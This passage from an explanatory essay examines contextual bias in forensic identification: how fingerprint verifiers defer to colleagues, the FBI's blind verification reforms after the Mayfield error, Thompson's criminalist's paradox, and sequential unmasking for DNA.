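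If bias mostly affects difficult comparisons, a laboratory's overall error rate will be a poor measure of it. Most comparisons may be easy enough that contextual information would not change the examiner's conclusion, and these will dominate the average. An experiment that uses pairs of prints from ordinary casework can find no effect for the same reason. Print 17 from Madrid was difficult because it was unclear and closely resembled Mayfield's fingerprint.

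### Why nobody knows how many convictions are affected

Working examiners often receive potentially biasing facts. The best figure, which Dror cites, is that fingerprint experts learn about the suspect's criminal history over 40 per cent of the time. The figure does not measure how often such facts change a conclusion, and it leaves out confessions, other forensic results and what detectives mention in conversation.

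To estimate the number of wrongful convictions, we would need to know how often such facts point to an innocent person, how often the print is ambiguous enough for them to matter, how often they then produce a false match, and how often a court convicts because of it. The experiments don't measure these rates. Multiplying 40 per cent by the 17 per cent of decisions that changed in 2006 would be meaningless, because noise may explain much of the 17 per cent and none of those changes was a false match prompted by a story.

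Counting known mistakes doesn't solve the problem either, because false matches usually come to light by luck. Simon Cole's *More than zero* (2005) describes the case of Stephan Cowans, who spent six and a half years in prison for the non-fatal shooting of a Boston police officer. The only evidence against him was a fingerprint and eyewitness testimony. DNA testing then showed he was not the attacker, and the police admitted the fingerprint evidence was wrong. Cowans was the first person convicted on fingerprint evidence to be cleared by DNA. Several experts, including some for the defence, had accepted the false match.

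Without DNA to test, the match would probably still count as correct. Many cases have no DNA evidence, so we can't infer the number of false matches from the few that DNA has exposed. Even when a match is known to be false, it is hard to tell whether case facts, a close resemblance or carelessness caused it.

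## Does a second examiner help if the first conclusion is known?

In verification, the last step of ACE-V, another examiner repeats the comparison. The second examiner may notice that the first compared the wrong finger, overlooked a difference or marked a minutia that the latent print doesn't clearly show. The two may also see the same features but disagree about whether there are enough for a match, so a laboratory that requires both to agree should report fewer doubtful matches.

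A second examination works as a check only if the second examiner can reach a different conclusion. An examiner who hears that a skilled colleague has matched two prints has good reason to believe it, because skilled colleagues are usually right. Relying on the colleague is therefore a sensible way to form an accurate opinion. But the laboratory already has the colleague's opinion, so the more the second examiner relies on it, the less the second examination adds.

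Suppose that each examiner wrongly declares a match on 0.5 per cent of pairs of prints from different people, or 1 pair in 200. If two examiners work independently, both will make this mistake on 1 pair in 40,000. Now suppose the verifier follows the first examiner half the time and works independently otherwise. The verifier will then repeat slightly more than half of the first examiner's false matches, so both will err on about 1 pair in 400, roughly a hundred times as often as when both work independently.

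### Thousands of identifications without a dispute

Michael Wieners became head of one of the FBI's latent print units in 2001. He told the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General that he had never had to resolve a dispute between an examiner and a verifier, although his unit had completed thousands of identifications. The rules required staff to refer any such dispute to a supervisor or unit chief.

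The Inspector General recognised that first examiners may have been cautious because they knew someone would check their work, or that the check may have been weak. Both would produce the same record, since a verifier signs the same form whether they looked hard and found nothing wrong or barely looked.

Caution is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Ulery and colleagues found that examiners fail to repeat about one in ten of their own identifications. Ordinary casework may be easier, and examiners may take more care with it. But if independent verifiers had rejected even one identification in 500, then 3,000 identifications would have produced about six disputes, and the chance of none would have been about one in 400.

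Some refusals may also have gone unrecorded. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), examiners at the time could choose their own verifiers and consult them. If a verifier declined to confirm a match, a supervisor could pick another one without documenting the refusal. Wieners may therefore have heard of no disputes even if some verifiers had objected. That would mean the verifiers were more independent than the lack of reported disputes suggests, but the procedure would be no stronger, because a match could still be confirmed after a verifier refused.

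By 2011 the FBI had changed its procedures, and every examiner the Inspector General interviewed for the follow-up had been involved in at least a few disagreements with a verifier. They said disagreements were still infrequent, but nobody expected a verifier to agree any more. The prints had presumably not become much harder, so this suggests the earlier procedures had discouraged or hidden some disagreement.

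### What happens when people know an earlier answer?

Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim tested this directly in 2009 with 43 fingerprint experts and 86 medical students, who all judged the same six pairs of prints. Sixteen of the experts received a worksheet with the supposed conclusions of an internationally known examiner and a copy of an official report. Twelve received conclusions attributed to an ordinary trained examiner, and 15 received no earlier conclusions. The students were divided in the same way.

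The earlier conclusions influenced both experts and students, but they made the experts more reluctant to declare a match, the opposite of what the Mayfield case would lead us to expect. This reluctance is not necessarily good, since a verifier who is too reluctant will reject correct matches. There were twice as many students as experts, and the students made about six times as many errors per person.

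The experiment is weak evidence that verifiers would resist a colleague's false match in real casework, because the experts may have guessed its purpose and become wary of declaring a match.

In the 2025 face experiment by Curley and colleagues, members of the public were in a position much like a verifier's because they heard a super-recogniser's supposed opinion before judging each photograph. When falsely told that the faces did not match, they made more errors, were slightly less confident and took an average of 3.9 seconds to decide, compared with 2.9 seconds when they heard no opinion. A false report of a match had no detectable effect on speed or confidence. If verifiers react similarly, a laboratory may not be able to tell from their speed or confidence that a colleague has misled them into a match.

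The experiment may understate the influence of a real colleague, because the super-recogniser's supposed opinion was right only half the time, and participants who noticed this had reason to ignore it. Curley and colleagues also concluded that skill at recognising faces did not protect participants from this influence. Their test of that skill is weak evidence for this, because scores on it did not predict overall accuracy in the experiment either.

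Knowing another person's view can also help. Curley and colleagues cite research by Dowsett and Burton in which people matched faces more accurately in pairs than alone, partly because the weaker partner adopted the stronger partner's answers. This is a good argument for letting examiners discuss difficult prints. However, a laboratory should count the conclusion they reach together as one better opinion rather than two separate ones.

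The most direct evidence from real casework comes from a European study of firearms examinations, which Scurich and Albright (2026) describe in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*. The odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. For example, if informed verifiers disagreed in 2 per cent of cases, uninformed ones would disagree in about 9 per cent. Knowing the first conclusion made more difference when the first examiner had the higher professional status, as we would expect if verifiers were deferring to colleagues. Nobody knew the right answers in these cases, so the study can't show how many of the extra disagreements caught an error.

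Scurich and Albright call verification by an informed examiner "worse than ineffective". That seems too strong a description of how well it catches errors, since the verifier in the example above followed a colleague half the time and still stopped nearly half of the false matches. Such verification becomes harmful when a court hears that two examiners reached the conclusion independently and trusts the match more than it should.

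### Can two uninformed examiners make the same mistake?

In the FBI and Noblis accuracy study of 2011, 169 examiners made six false identifications. No two examiners made this mistake on the same pair of prints, so an independent second examination would probably have caught all six. An average of about 23 examiners judged each of the 744 pairs, so others had roughly 130 chances to repeat one of the mistakes.

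False exclusions, where an examiner wrongly decides that two prints come from different fingers, were much more common. Ulery and colleagues report that 85 per cent of examiners made at least one. They estimated that a second examiner who did not know the first conclusion would catch 81 per cent of these errors and repeat the other 19 per cent. The overall rate of false exclusions was only 7.5 per cent, so examiners were about two and a half times as likely to make this mistake on a pair that had already misled someone else. This happened without the examiners influencing each other, because some pairs are more misleading than others.

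The same can happen with false matches. On one close non-match in the Chinese proficiency test, 28 per cent of results were false identifications. Scurich and Albright describe a 2023 firearms test in which about 280 examiners decided whether a known gun had fired each of four bullets. It had fired none. For each of three bullets that came from another gun, 18 to 20 per cent of examiners declared a match. Some had assumed that the test must contain a match, so this shared expectation, as well as the bullets themselves, may have misled them. One examiner who erred had asked a colleague to verify his conclusions. The colleague knew what they were and agreed without further discussion.

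Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that examiners make false matches on 0.5 per cent of pairs overall, but that all of these errors occur on the one pair in 50 that is misleading. Each examiner then has a 25 per cent chance of declaring a false match on a misleading pair. The table shows how often both examiners would do so.

| Verifier | Mistakes equally likely on every pair | Mistakes only on misleading pairs |
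|---|---|---|
| Works independently | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 800 |
| Follows the first examiner half the time | About 1 in 400 | 1 in 320 |

In an invented example, hiding the first conclusion from the second examiner prevents 99 per cent of shared mistakes if every pair of prints is equally risky, but only 60 per cent if the risk comes from misleadingly similar pairs. The same problem arises with a print like the one from Madrid, which closely resembled Mayfield's. A verifier who did not know about the FBI's match would have been more likely to reject it than Massey or Moses were, but could still have made the same mistake.

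### What the FBI changed

Blind verification is a second examination by someone who does not know the first conclusion. After the Mayfield error, a review team from outside the FBI's latent print units proposed one blind verification for each laboratory report. The verifier would receive the matched prints together with decoys, which are test items with known answers. Up to 10 per cent of these packages would contain no prints that an earlier examiner had matched, so a verifier could never assume that there was a match to find.

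The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses to the Fingerprint Misidentification* supported the idea but found a flaw in the plan. The blind verification would come first in each case, and only that package would contain two unmarked photographs of latent prints. The verifier would therefore know when a test was possible and could be less careful afterwards. The Inspector General recommended putting decoy non-matches into a small percentage of all verifications, without involving the first examiner in choosing them.

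Decoys also have to be difficult. If a decoy obviously doesn't match, the verifier can quickly work out which prints a colleague has matched. One of the examiners advising the inquiry warned that challenging non-matches are rare and would be hard to find. (The library of close non-matches that Eldridge and colleagues have since built might help.)

The FBI tried to make decoys but gave up because the work was difficult and slow. By 2011 it had instead introduced blind verification for "single conclusions", cases in which examiners had identified, excluded or reached an inconclusive result on only one latent print. A single identification received both an ordinary verification and a blind one. The Madrid print would have qualified, because it was the only print the laboratory had matched to Mayfield.

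Sending verifiers exclusions and inconclusive results as well as identifications served much the same purpose as using decoys. If a laboratory blindly verifies only identifications, a verifier who receives a case can infer that the first examiner made an identification. The FBI's blind verifiers knew that they also received prints nobody had matched. Unlike decoys, these were real cases without known answers, so the laboratory could not use them to measure how often a verifier was wrong.

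The rules determined most of the cases that went to blind verification, and supervisors could add others. Supervisors also chose a verifier from a different team, to reduce the chance that the verifier had overheard anything about the case. The verifier received unmarked photographs because images from the database screen would have revealed that a computer search had produced the candidate. Examiners told the Inspector General that they could not guess the first examiner's conclusion.

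Where examiners had matched several prints to one person, the verifier still knew the conclusion and which finger to look at. The FBI wanted to concentrate on the cases with the highest risk of error. This is reasonable, since several prints are unlikely to resemble the same wrong person's prints by chance. But an examiner who has matched one print to a suspect may expect the next to match too, so several matches are not always as independent as they look.

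A second examiner's disagreement is only useful if the laboratory doesn't talk the examiner out of it. In 2006 the Inspector General worried that a verifier could be "talked into" agreement, and recommended giving disputed prints to a new examiner who would start again. The FBI kept its system of discussion, in which the two examiners first tried to agree. If they couldn't, the unit chief had them each write out a ridge-by-ridge analysis and exchange papers, and then brought in a third examiner. Disputes that remained went to more senior managers and finally to a special board.

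The FBI did start blindly verifying any identification that emerged from a dispute before reporting it, which was an important safeguard. It also began to require a written record of every disagreement, including those that examiners settled informally. The report sent to investigators still did not mention these disagreements, but the laboratory kept the record in the case file and gave it to prosecutors when a lawyer asked for the examiner's documents. This record matters almost as much as the blind verification, because a defence lawyer would want to know if a verifier had at first rejected a match.

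The Inspector General was satisfied with these reforms and closed all four recommendations on verification. That judgment was based on written procedures and interviews. The follow-up gives no figures for how often blind verifiers disagreed or how many false matches they prevented.

### Blind verification and hidden tests in Houston

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports 40 blind verifications between 2015 and 2018 in the firearms section of the Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police. In eight of them, the two examiners reached different conclusions.

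Houston's rate of one disagreement in five isn't directly comparable with Wieners's figure of none in thousands. Houston's examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases, and Houston counted every difference, while Wieners was talking about disputes that reached him. With only 40 verifications, Houston's true rate could be from about 9 to 36 per cent. Still, Houston's result shows that competent examiners in one laboratory can differ fairly often when they don't know each other's answers.

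The examiners settled all eight disagreements by discussion, so none went to a third examiner. We don't know whether they accepted the better argument or deferred to the more senior examiner. It would be useful for laboratories to publish both original conclusions along with the final one.

Houston also used decoys successfully, although it tested the whole laboratory and not just verifiers. Its quality staff invent cases with false names and offences and submit them as if they came from the police. By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 hidden tests and blind verifications, all satisfactorily, and had recognised only 51 as tests. They recognised some because the handwriting on the form was too neat for a police officer. An analyst who spots a test wins a coffee-shop gift card, and one who mistakes a real case for a test pays a dollar.

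The fingerprint section completed 107 hidden comparison tests, and only one was discovered. Six of the tests went through full confirmation, and examiners identified the right person every time. This is encouraging, but the tests used the fingerprints of staff whose records were in the database under false names, so they mostly checked whether examiners could find the true source. They did not deliberately present examiners with a close non-match like Mayfield's.

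*Blind testing in firearms* covers 51 blind test cases in Houston between 2015 and 2021, with 570 determinations and no unsatisfactory results. But examiners answered "inconclusive" in 40.3 per cent of the comparisons where the true answer was either that the bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun or that they came from different guns. Two examiners can therefore disagree in a blind verification without either making what the laboratory would count as an error.

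Hundl and colleagues put the cost of materials for the hidden fingerprint tests at $20 in 2018, while the commercial proficiency tests that year cost about $6,000. Most of the expense is staff time, and they suggest a laboratory needs at least two full-time people to run a hidden testing programme. A small laboratory may not be able to afford that, but the FBI presumably could.

### How one biased judgment supports the next

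An earlier judgment can also influence a later one outside verification. Dror uses the term "bias cascade" for the spread of the same biasing information from one person to another. For example, a crime scene investigator learns that a suspect has a criminal record, which affects what evidence the investigator collects, and then tells the fingerprint examiner about the record.

In a "bias snowball", people who have been influenced add their own conclusions to what the next person hears. Suppose a DNA analyst learns that an eyewitness has identified the suspect, and this sways the analyst's reading of an unclear mixture. A fingerprint examiner then hears about both the identification and the DNA result. Because the DNA result seems to confirm the identification, the case looks stronger to the examiner than it did to the analyst, even if the witness was wrong.

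Dror treats verification by an informed examiner as a cascade, because whatever misled the first examiner can mislead the second in the same way. By his own definitions, it often seems closer to a snowball. The verifier may hear the same case facts as the first examiner, and also learns that an expert has declared a match.

The size of these effects is harder to establish. Studies such as the European firearms study provide evidence of bias at single steps, but Dror acknowledges that researchers have seldom looked at how bias builds up across a whole case. A clear DNA profile from one person should stop that buildup, because the analyst has little room to be influenced.

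A court that doesn't know about these influences will count the same evidence twice. Jurors hear the eyewitness and then a DNA result that partly reflects what the eyewitness said, and they treat the two as separate reasons to convict. Dror reports that in April 2024 an Oregon court, facing a simple version of this problem, barred prosecutors from presenting a second firearms examiner's verification of the first one's conclusions, because the second examiner had known those conclusions before starting.

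## Should an examiner use everything that is known about a case?

Blind verification keeps information from examiners, but some of what laboratories might withhold is good evidence. Suppose a suspect confesses to touching the object on which the police found a latent print. Some confessions are false, but most people who admit touching something probably did. The confession makes it more likely that the suspect left the print, so it seems irrational for the examiner to ignore it.

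This objection rests on what philosophers call the principle of total evidence, which requires anyone judging a probability to consider all the relevant evidence they have. Sikorski, who discusses the principle in connection with forensic science, quotes a 1950 example from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap wrote that everybody would regard it as wrong for a judge to disregard relevant facts when estimating the probability of a defendant's guilt.

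### Could case facts make examiners more accurate?

Curley and colleagues make a similar argument about forensic examiners. They think using case facts might sometimes lead to better decisions, though they don't recommend that examiners start doing so. They suggest that more than half the pairs in real casework match, compared with half in most experiments, so facts that incline an examiner towards a match would usually favour the correct answer. This is plausible when the police already have a suspect, but not when an examiner is working through a list of 20 database candidates, of whom at most one left the print.

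They also cite Whitman and Koppl, who argued that it may be rational for examiners to combine their prior beliefs about a suspect with the physical evidence. *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* (2015) offers a comparison with statistics, where researchers often prefer a slightly biased estimation method because its results tend to be closer to the true value.

In a later *Reply* to a critical letter, Curley's group cited an experiment by Stevenage and Bennett in which people compared fingerprints after learning the result of a DNA test. The DNA result helped them when it pointed to the right answer and harmed them when it didn't. The net effect of case facts in real laboratories must therefore depend on how often those facts are right. Researchers can't learn that from an experiment, because they choose how often to mislead people.

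The *Reply* also suggests that case facts can serve as a "sanity check". If a result conflicts with everything else in a case, someone may have mislabelled or contaminated a sample. This check is useful, but a supervisor who knows the case could notice the conflict and order a second test without telling the examiner why. Inman and Rudin, two forensic scientists, had earlier described laboratories running useless tests because the analysts had misunderstood the case. Somebody has to know enough about the case to choose the right test, but a different person can interpret the result.

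Curley and colleagues make a weaker argument from the Georgia rape case. They suggest that case facts may make examiners more consistent, since the original analysts agreed about the DNA mixture while the 17 who did not know the facts gave three different answers. But there were only two original analysts, and if they agreed because both had heard about the same testimony, their agreement is worth very little as evidence.

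### How a more accurate examiner can mislead a court

William Thompson, who studies forensic evidence at the University of California, Irvine, accepts that an examiner who relies on a confession may be right more often. But in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?* (2011), he argues that relying on the confession can also make the court more likely to make a mistake. He calls this the criminalist's paradox.

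The argument depends on measuring the strength of evidence by its likelihood ratio. For a reported match, this is the probability of the report if the suspect left the print, divided by its probability if someone else did. A court can combine the match with other evidence by taking the odds that the suspect left the print, given the other evidence, and multiplying them by this ratio. If those odds are 2 to 1 and the ratio is 10, they become 20 to 1.

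False matches are rare, so even a small increase in them can greatly reduce the ratio. In Thompson's example, an examiner who knows nothing about the case declares a false match once in 10,000 comparisons with the wrong person. If hearing about a confession raises this to once in 1,000 and nothing else changes, a reported match loses 90 per cent of its value as evidence.

In practice, correct matches would increase too, and a simple model can show both effects. In the model, an examiner gives every pair of prints a similarity score. Pairs from different fingers score 0 on average, and pairs from the same finger score 2. The scores in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, so the groups overlap. The examiner declares a match when the score is above a threshold, and lowers the threshold from 1.5 to 1.0 after hearing of a confession.

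| Threshold | Same-finger pairs declared a match | Different-finger pairs declared a match | Likelihood ratio of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% | 10.4 |
| 1.0 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 5.3 |

Suppose 90 per cent of suspects who confess really did leave the print. Among 1,000 such suspects, lowering the threshold produces about 135 more correct matches and nine more false ones. The examiner is now right 84 per cent of the time instead of 72 per cent, but the evidence from a match is only about half as strong as before.

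Accuracy is a misleading measure here. An examiner who declared a match in all 1,000 cases without looking at any prints would be right 90 per cent of the time, more often than with either threshold. But the court would learn nothing from the reports that it did not already know from the confessions.

A court that has heard the confession might put the odds that the suspect left the print at 9 to 1. The examiner then reports a match. If the court assumes the examiner used the usual threshold, it multiplies those odds by 10.4 and gets 93 to 1. But the examiner used the lower threshold, so the correct odds are 48 to 1. The court has counted the confession twice, once directly and once through its effect on the examiner, and its estimate of the chance that someone else left the print is about half what it should be.

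The mistake is larger for pairs that score between 1.0 and 1.5, which the examiner matched only because of the confession. Scores in that range are only about 1.6 times as common for the same finger as for different fingers, so the odds should be about 15 to 1, but the court still believes they are 93 to 1.

A lower threshold has one advantage for the court. If the examiner does not declare a match, that is stronger evidence in the suspect's favour, because it divides the odds by 5.3 instead of 3. The double counting happens because the court doesn't know which threshold the examiner used. If it did, it could give either result its proper weight.

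Thompson's real example is Josiah Sutton, a young Texan convicted of rape. The victim identified him as her attacker, and an analyst concluded that a mixed sample might contain his DNA. Later DNA testing excluded him. The analyst knew about the identification before doing the original test. The victim knew about the DNA result when she testified, and this seems to have strengthened her otherwise shaky identification. The jury heard two pieces of evidence that appeared to confirm each other, but each may have depended partly on the other.

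The *Reply* accepts that the paradox is an important argument against using case facts. It adds that the paradox may be only theoretical if the examiner's conclusion and the verdict are both correct, and proposes teaching jurors that items of evidence can be linked. The point about correct outcomes holds for any single case, but a court can't know in advance which confessions are true. Fingerprint evidence is most valuable when the other evidence is wrong, but an examiner who follows that other evidence can't help in those cases.

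Teaching jurors would help only if someone could tell them how much the confession influenced the examiner, and the examiner probably doesn't know. Thompson cites an experiment in which shoppers compared pairs of socks and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. When asked, they denied that position had affected their choice and praised the quality of the socks.

### What a lower threshold does to verdicts

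Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, built a more realistic version of the threshold model and fitted it to the results of the large FBI and Noblis accuracy study, so that the model's examiners identify and exclude prints about as often as the real ones did. The model's threshold for an identification was 2.97 standard deviations above the average score for different fingers, which gives an identification a likelihood ratio of about 500. Lowering the threshold to 2.75 cuts the ratio to about 250, and lowering it to 2 cuts the ratio to less than 40.

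He then added a simple legal system with one eyewitness, who identifies 80 per cent of guilty suspects and 30 per cent of innocent ones. The court convicts if both the witness and the examiner identify the suspect. It convicts half the time if the witness identifies the suspect and the examiner's result is inconclusive, and it acquits in every other case.

| Threshold for identification | Threshold for exclusion | Guilty suspects convicted | Innocent suspects convicted |
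|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.25 | 62.4% | 1.6% |
| 2.5 | 0.75 | 69.6% | 3.5% |
| 2.0 | 0.25 | 74.4% | 6.3% |

In this model, lowering both thresholds by one standard deviation convicts about a fifth more of the guilty and four times as many of the innocent. Albright, Baltimore and colleagues (2023) write in *Science, evidence, law, and justice* that the analysis "proves" lower thresholds can markedly increase the risk to innocent people.

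That is true of the model, but false identifications cause little of the increase. At the lowest thresholds in the table, they account for only about 0.7 of the 6.3 percentage points. The rest comes from innocent people whom the examiner would previously have excluded. They now get an inconclusive result, and half of those the witness picks out are convicted. If only the identification threshold fell, from 3 to 2, the share of innocent suspects convicted would rise from 1.6 to 1.9 per cent. The model therefore shows mainly that failing to exclude innocent people is dangerous in a legal system that often convicts on an inconclusive result. It does not show how often real courts do so, and Thompson does not claim that his conviction rates are realistic.

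Thompson also concedes that examiners might improve the overall results if they could tell strong cases from weak ones and adjusted the threshold to suit. He scored each set of verdicts by adding one point for a correct verdict, subtracting one for a false acquittal and subtracting ten for a false conviction. The highest thresholds score best when only 10 per cent of suspects are guilty, but the lowest score best when 90 per cent are, because there are then many guilty people to convict and few innocent people to harm.

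He gives several reasons why examiners still shouldn't do this. They mostly hear about the other evidence from police and prosecutors, whose account may be incomplete or slanted, and judging the strength of the whole case is not their job. An innocent suspect would also face a greater risk of conviction when the other evidence looked strong, which many legal traditions would not accept even if the practice led to better verdicts on average. He argues that examiners who do adjust their thresholds should at least disclose it.

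Case facts may change how similar the prints look to an examiner, as well as how much similarity the examiner demands. The reasoning above assumes only the second effect. Green found more agreement in the Madrid print when he reread it after seeing Mayfield's. That is like raising the similarity score of two prints from different fingers, and a fixed threshold does not protect against it.

Contextual bias limits what laboratories can gain by abandoning thresholds for declaring a match. In parts of Europe, examiners instead report how strongly the evidence supports a common source. They therefore have no threshold to change without disclosing it, but as Thompson acknowledges, an examiner who has heard about an eyewitness might report a higher likelihood ratio.

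### Which facts are relevant to the task?

In 2015 the National Commission on Forensic Science, which advised the US Department of Justice, recommended in *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* that examiners rely only on facts relevant to their task. The commission counted information as task-relevant if an examiner needs it to draw conclusions about the question at issue from the physical evidence, by correctly applying an accepted method. This can include information that an examiner can't see in the print.

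Thompson states the test mathematically. Let E be what the examiner observes in the two prints, H the hypothesis that they have the same source, A the hypothesis that they have different sources, and C some fact about the case. C is relevant if it changes the probability of E given H or of E given A. If it changes neither, it is irrelevant, even if it makes H itself more probable.

A print left on a curved surface may look distorted even when it comes from the suspect's finger, so the examiner should know about the surface. If the police collected a suspect's shoe six months after the crime, wear could explain why it differs from a shoeprint at the scene. But a confession does not change how similar two prints look, whether they come from the same finger or different fingers.

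The *Reply* objects that this distinction is less clear than it looks, and that examiners may need to know things like how rare a feature is or how a database search works. These examples are consistent with the definition, because both facts affect how much similarity we should expect between prints from different fingers. But they show that a fact can be both relevant and biasing. Thompson's test implies that the examiner should know when a candidate came from a database search, because such searches turn up close non-matches. The FBI now hides this information from its blind verifiers.

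Not all examiners follow the commission's definition. Gardner, Kelley and colleagues (2019) asked analysts in several disciplines what information they considered relevant to their work. According to the *Reply*, roughly 20 to 30 per cent would review a confession and 6 to 10 per cent would review the suspect's criminal history. A laboratory therefore can't rely on its staff to apply the definition unprompted, although these results don't show that the definition is wrong.

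### Does it matter who was looking after the child?

The fiercest dispute about relevance concerns forensic pathologists, who examine bodies to determine the cause of death, such as a head injury. They often also determine the manner of death, which on an American death certificate is natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined.

For *Cognitive bias in forensic pathology decisions*, Dror, Melinek and colleagues (2021) emailed a hypothetical case to 713 members of the National Association of Medical Examiners, and 133 responded. A child of three and a half had died shortly after reaching hospital, with a fractured skull, bleeding around the brain and bruises. The caretaker reported finding the child unresponsive on the living-room floor. All participants received the same medical information, but the researchers randomly told some that the child was Black and in the care of the mother's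 boyfriend, and others that the child was white and in the care of a grandmother.

| Version of the case | Homicide | Accident | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black child, mother's boyfriend (65 participants) | 23 | 4 | 38 |
| White child, grandmother (68 participants) | 9 | 19 | 40 |

Most participants in both groups said they could not determine the manner of death. Among those who decided, 85 per cent chose homicide in the first version and 32 per cent in the second, a difference far too large to attribute to chance.

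Dror, Melinek and colleagues changed the child's race and the caretaker together, so, as they acknowledged, their experiment can't show which of the two influenced the participants. They also examined ten years of death certificates for young children in Nevada. Pathologists and coroners had ruled 36 per cent of unnatural deaths of Black children homicides, compared with 24 per cent for white children. They noted that the true homicide rates might differ between the two groups, so these figures don't show that race affected the rulings either.

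The study drew demands for its retraction and 22 letters in the journal that published it. Forensic Magazine's *Journal Editor Calls Out 'Emotional' Response to Controversial Study* reports that the investigations the journal requested found no grounds to retract it.

The critics' most important argument was that a pathologist ought to consider the caretaker's identity. New Thinking quotes their letter, which cited a study putting the odds ratio for abuse at 169.2 when the caretaker was a boyfriend and 0.34 when it was a grandmother, a nearly 500-fold difference. If those figures are even roughly right, a careful pathologist who sees ambiguous injuries should suspect homicide more in the version with the boyfriend. The experiment alone therefore can't distinguish bias from a reasonable use of background information. However, this argument gives no reason to consider the child's race.

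Dror, Melinek and colleagues replied that judging an individual death by statistics about groups is an error called the ecological fallacy. The question was whether this boyfriend had killed this child. The critics answered that all diagnosis applies general statistics to individuals. They seem to be right, provided the pathologist treats the statistics as a starting probability and not as proof.

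Dror and his colleagues had a better reply, that the statistics may be partly circular. If pathologists are readier to call a death a homicide because a boyfriend was present, their rulings will increase the number of recorded homicides by boyfriends and give the next pathologist more reason to suspect one. Dror has since described this as a bias arising from the base rates that experts learn in their work. We don't know how much of the difference between boyfriends and grandmothers it could explain, but it is unlikely to account for a several-hundredfold difference.

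The commission's test is harder to apply to the caretaker's identity than to a confession. The caretaker's identity mainly changes how probable homicide was before anyone examined the body, which would make it irrelevant. But the critics also cited research suggesting that unrelated men who kill children are more likely than genetic fathers to use blunt force. If so, the caretaker's identity also affects which injuries to expect in a homicide, which would make it relevant.

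More fundamentally, the test is meant for people who interpret physical evidence, but a ruling on the manner of death covers more than that. A later study, *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* (2022), gave participants identical autopsy information about a death from a single gunshot wound. When the surrounding facts suggested homicide, they reached 181 final decisions of homicide and 10 of suicide. When the facts suggested suicide, only 25 decisions were homicide. Many participants changed their first, autopsy-based conclusion to fit the surrounding facts. The effect is very large, but an autopsy often can't show who pulled the trigger, so pathologists who ignored the circumstances would often have to answer "undetermined".

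In an abstract for a forensic science conference, AAFS (2016), pathologists complained that outsiders mistake their need for a wide range of information for cognitive bias. Dror also told the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, that pathologists need context to do their job, and that the real question is how they should use it.

### Who else has the context?

Carnap's example was a judge, who has to decide the whole case. A fingerprint examiner is closer to a witness. After hearing a confession, the examiner may reasonably believe that the suspect left the print. But the court needs to know what the prints show apart from the confession, and an examiner who has heard it can't reliably work that out. Withholding the confession from the examiner doesn't violate the principle of total evidence, as long as the person who makes the final decision receives both the confession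 and the examiner's findings.

The argument for shielding is therefore strong when an examiner reports to someone who also has the context. It is strongest when the law requires independent support, as in the Georgia rape case, because DNA analysts who rely on an accomplice's testimony cannot corroborate it. The argument also applies outside the courts. Thompson cites a study in which specialists interpreting ultrasound scans of the heart reported many more false positives when they knew the patient's history and other test results. This made the scans less useful to the doctor who would later combine all that information.

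The doctor who makes the diagnosis is in a different position, because nobody else will add the patient's history later. A doctor who ignored it would make worse decisions. Anyone who decides alone should use everything relevant but count each fact only once. For the doctor, this means trying not to let the history change what they see in the scan.

Pathologists do both jobs. The pathologist may be the only person who weighs the injuries and the circumstances together for the death certificate and the public health statistics based on it. But prosecutors may then present the pathologist's ruling on manner of death to a jury that already knows who was looking after the child. The critics of the 2021 study said that the courts were misusing the ruling, and Law360's *Justice Requires Excluding Manner Of Death As Evidence* argues that it should not be admitted at all. Excluding it would prevent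 the double counting without depriving the pathologist of information.

Dror, Melinek and colleagues propose that pathologists' reports state which non-medical facts they used and how these affected the conclusion. Suppose a pathologist thinks the circumstances alone make homicide four times as likely as an accident, and that the injuries are three times as probable in a homicide as in an accident. The combined odds of homicide are then 12 to 1. A jury that hears only the word "homicide" can't tell how much of the conclusion rests on the injuries and how much on the circumstances. If it hears the figure for the injuries, it can make up its own mind about the boyfriend.

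## How does linear sequential unmasking work, and has it been shown to work?

Under linear sequential unmasking (LSU), an examiner studies the trace (the latent print or other evidence from the crime scene) and records what it shows before seeing the reference sample. The laboratory then limits and logs any changes to that record. The reference sample could bias how the examiner interprets the trace, but the laboratory can't withhold it entirely, as it can a confession, because the examiner needs it for the comparison.

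### The first version was for DNA

In December 2007, eleven scientists and lawyers met in Washington to discuss how expectations affect the reading of DNA tests. *Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) sets out the procedure they recommended.

A DNA profile lists a person's alleles, the genetic variants found at each location the laboratory tests. When a sample is old, tiny or mixed, some alleles may not show up, and it may be unclear how many people contributed. An analyst who already knows the suspect's profile can unknowingly resolve these doubts in the way that makes the suspect fit.

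In the 2008 procedure, the analyst first interprets the crime scene sample alone, deciding which alleles it contains, how many people it came from, and how likely it is that some alleles are missing. The analyst also lists the alleles that would include or exclude a person as a contributor. Next, the analyst sees the profile of anyone whose DNA is expected in the sample, such as the victim of a sexual assault, and updates the list. The analyst then calculates what proportion of the population would fit the list. The analyst sees the suspects' profiles only after recording that figure, and then checks them against the list.

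The analyst has to calculate how rare a match would be before seeing the suspects' profiles, because otherwise the criteria for a match can loosen to fit a suspect. Suppose an analyst would accept a suspect who has a certain allele, but would also accept one who lacks it because the test may have missed something. Many more people could meet these criteria than criteria that require the allele. If the analyst settles the criteria only after seeing that the suspect has the allele, the report may state how rare it is to meet the strict criteria when the analyst was applying the loose ones.

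Krane and colleagues pointed out that laboratories already interpret samples this way in "cold hit" cases, where a DNA database search identifies someone who was not already a suspect. Before the search, the laboratory has no suspect's profile to look at.

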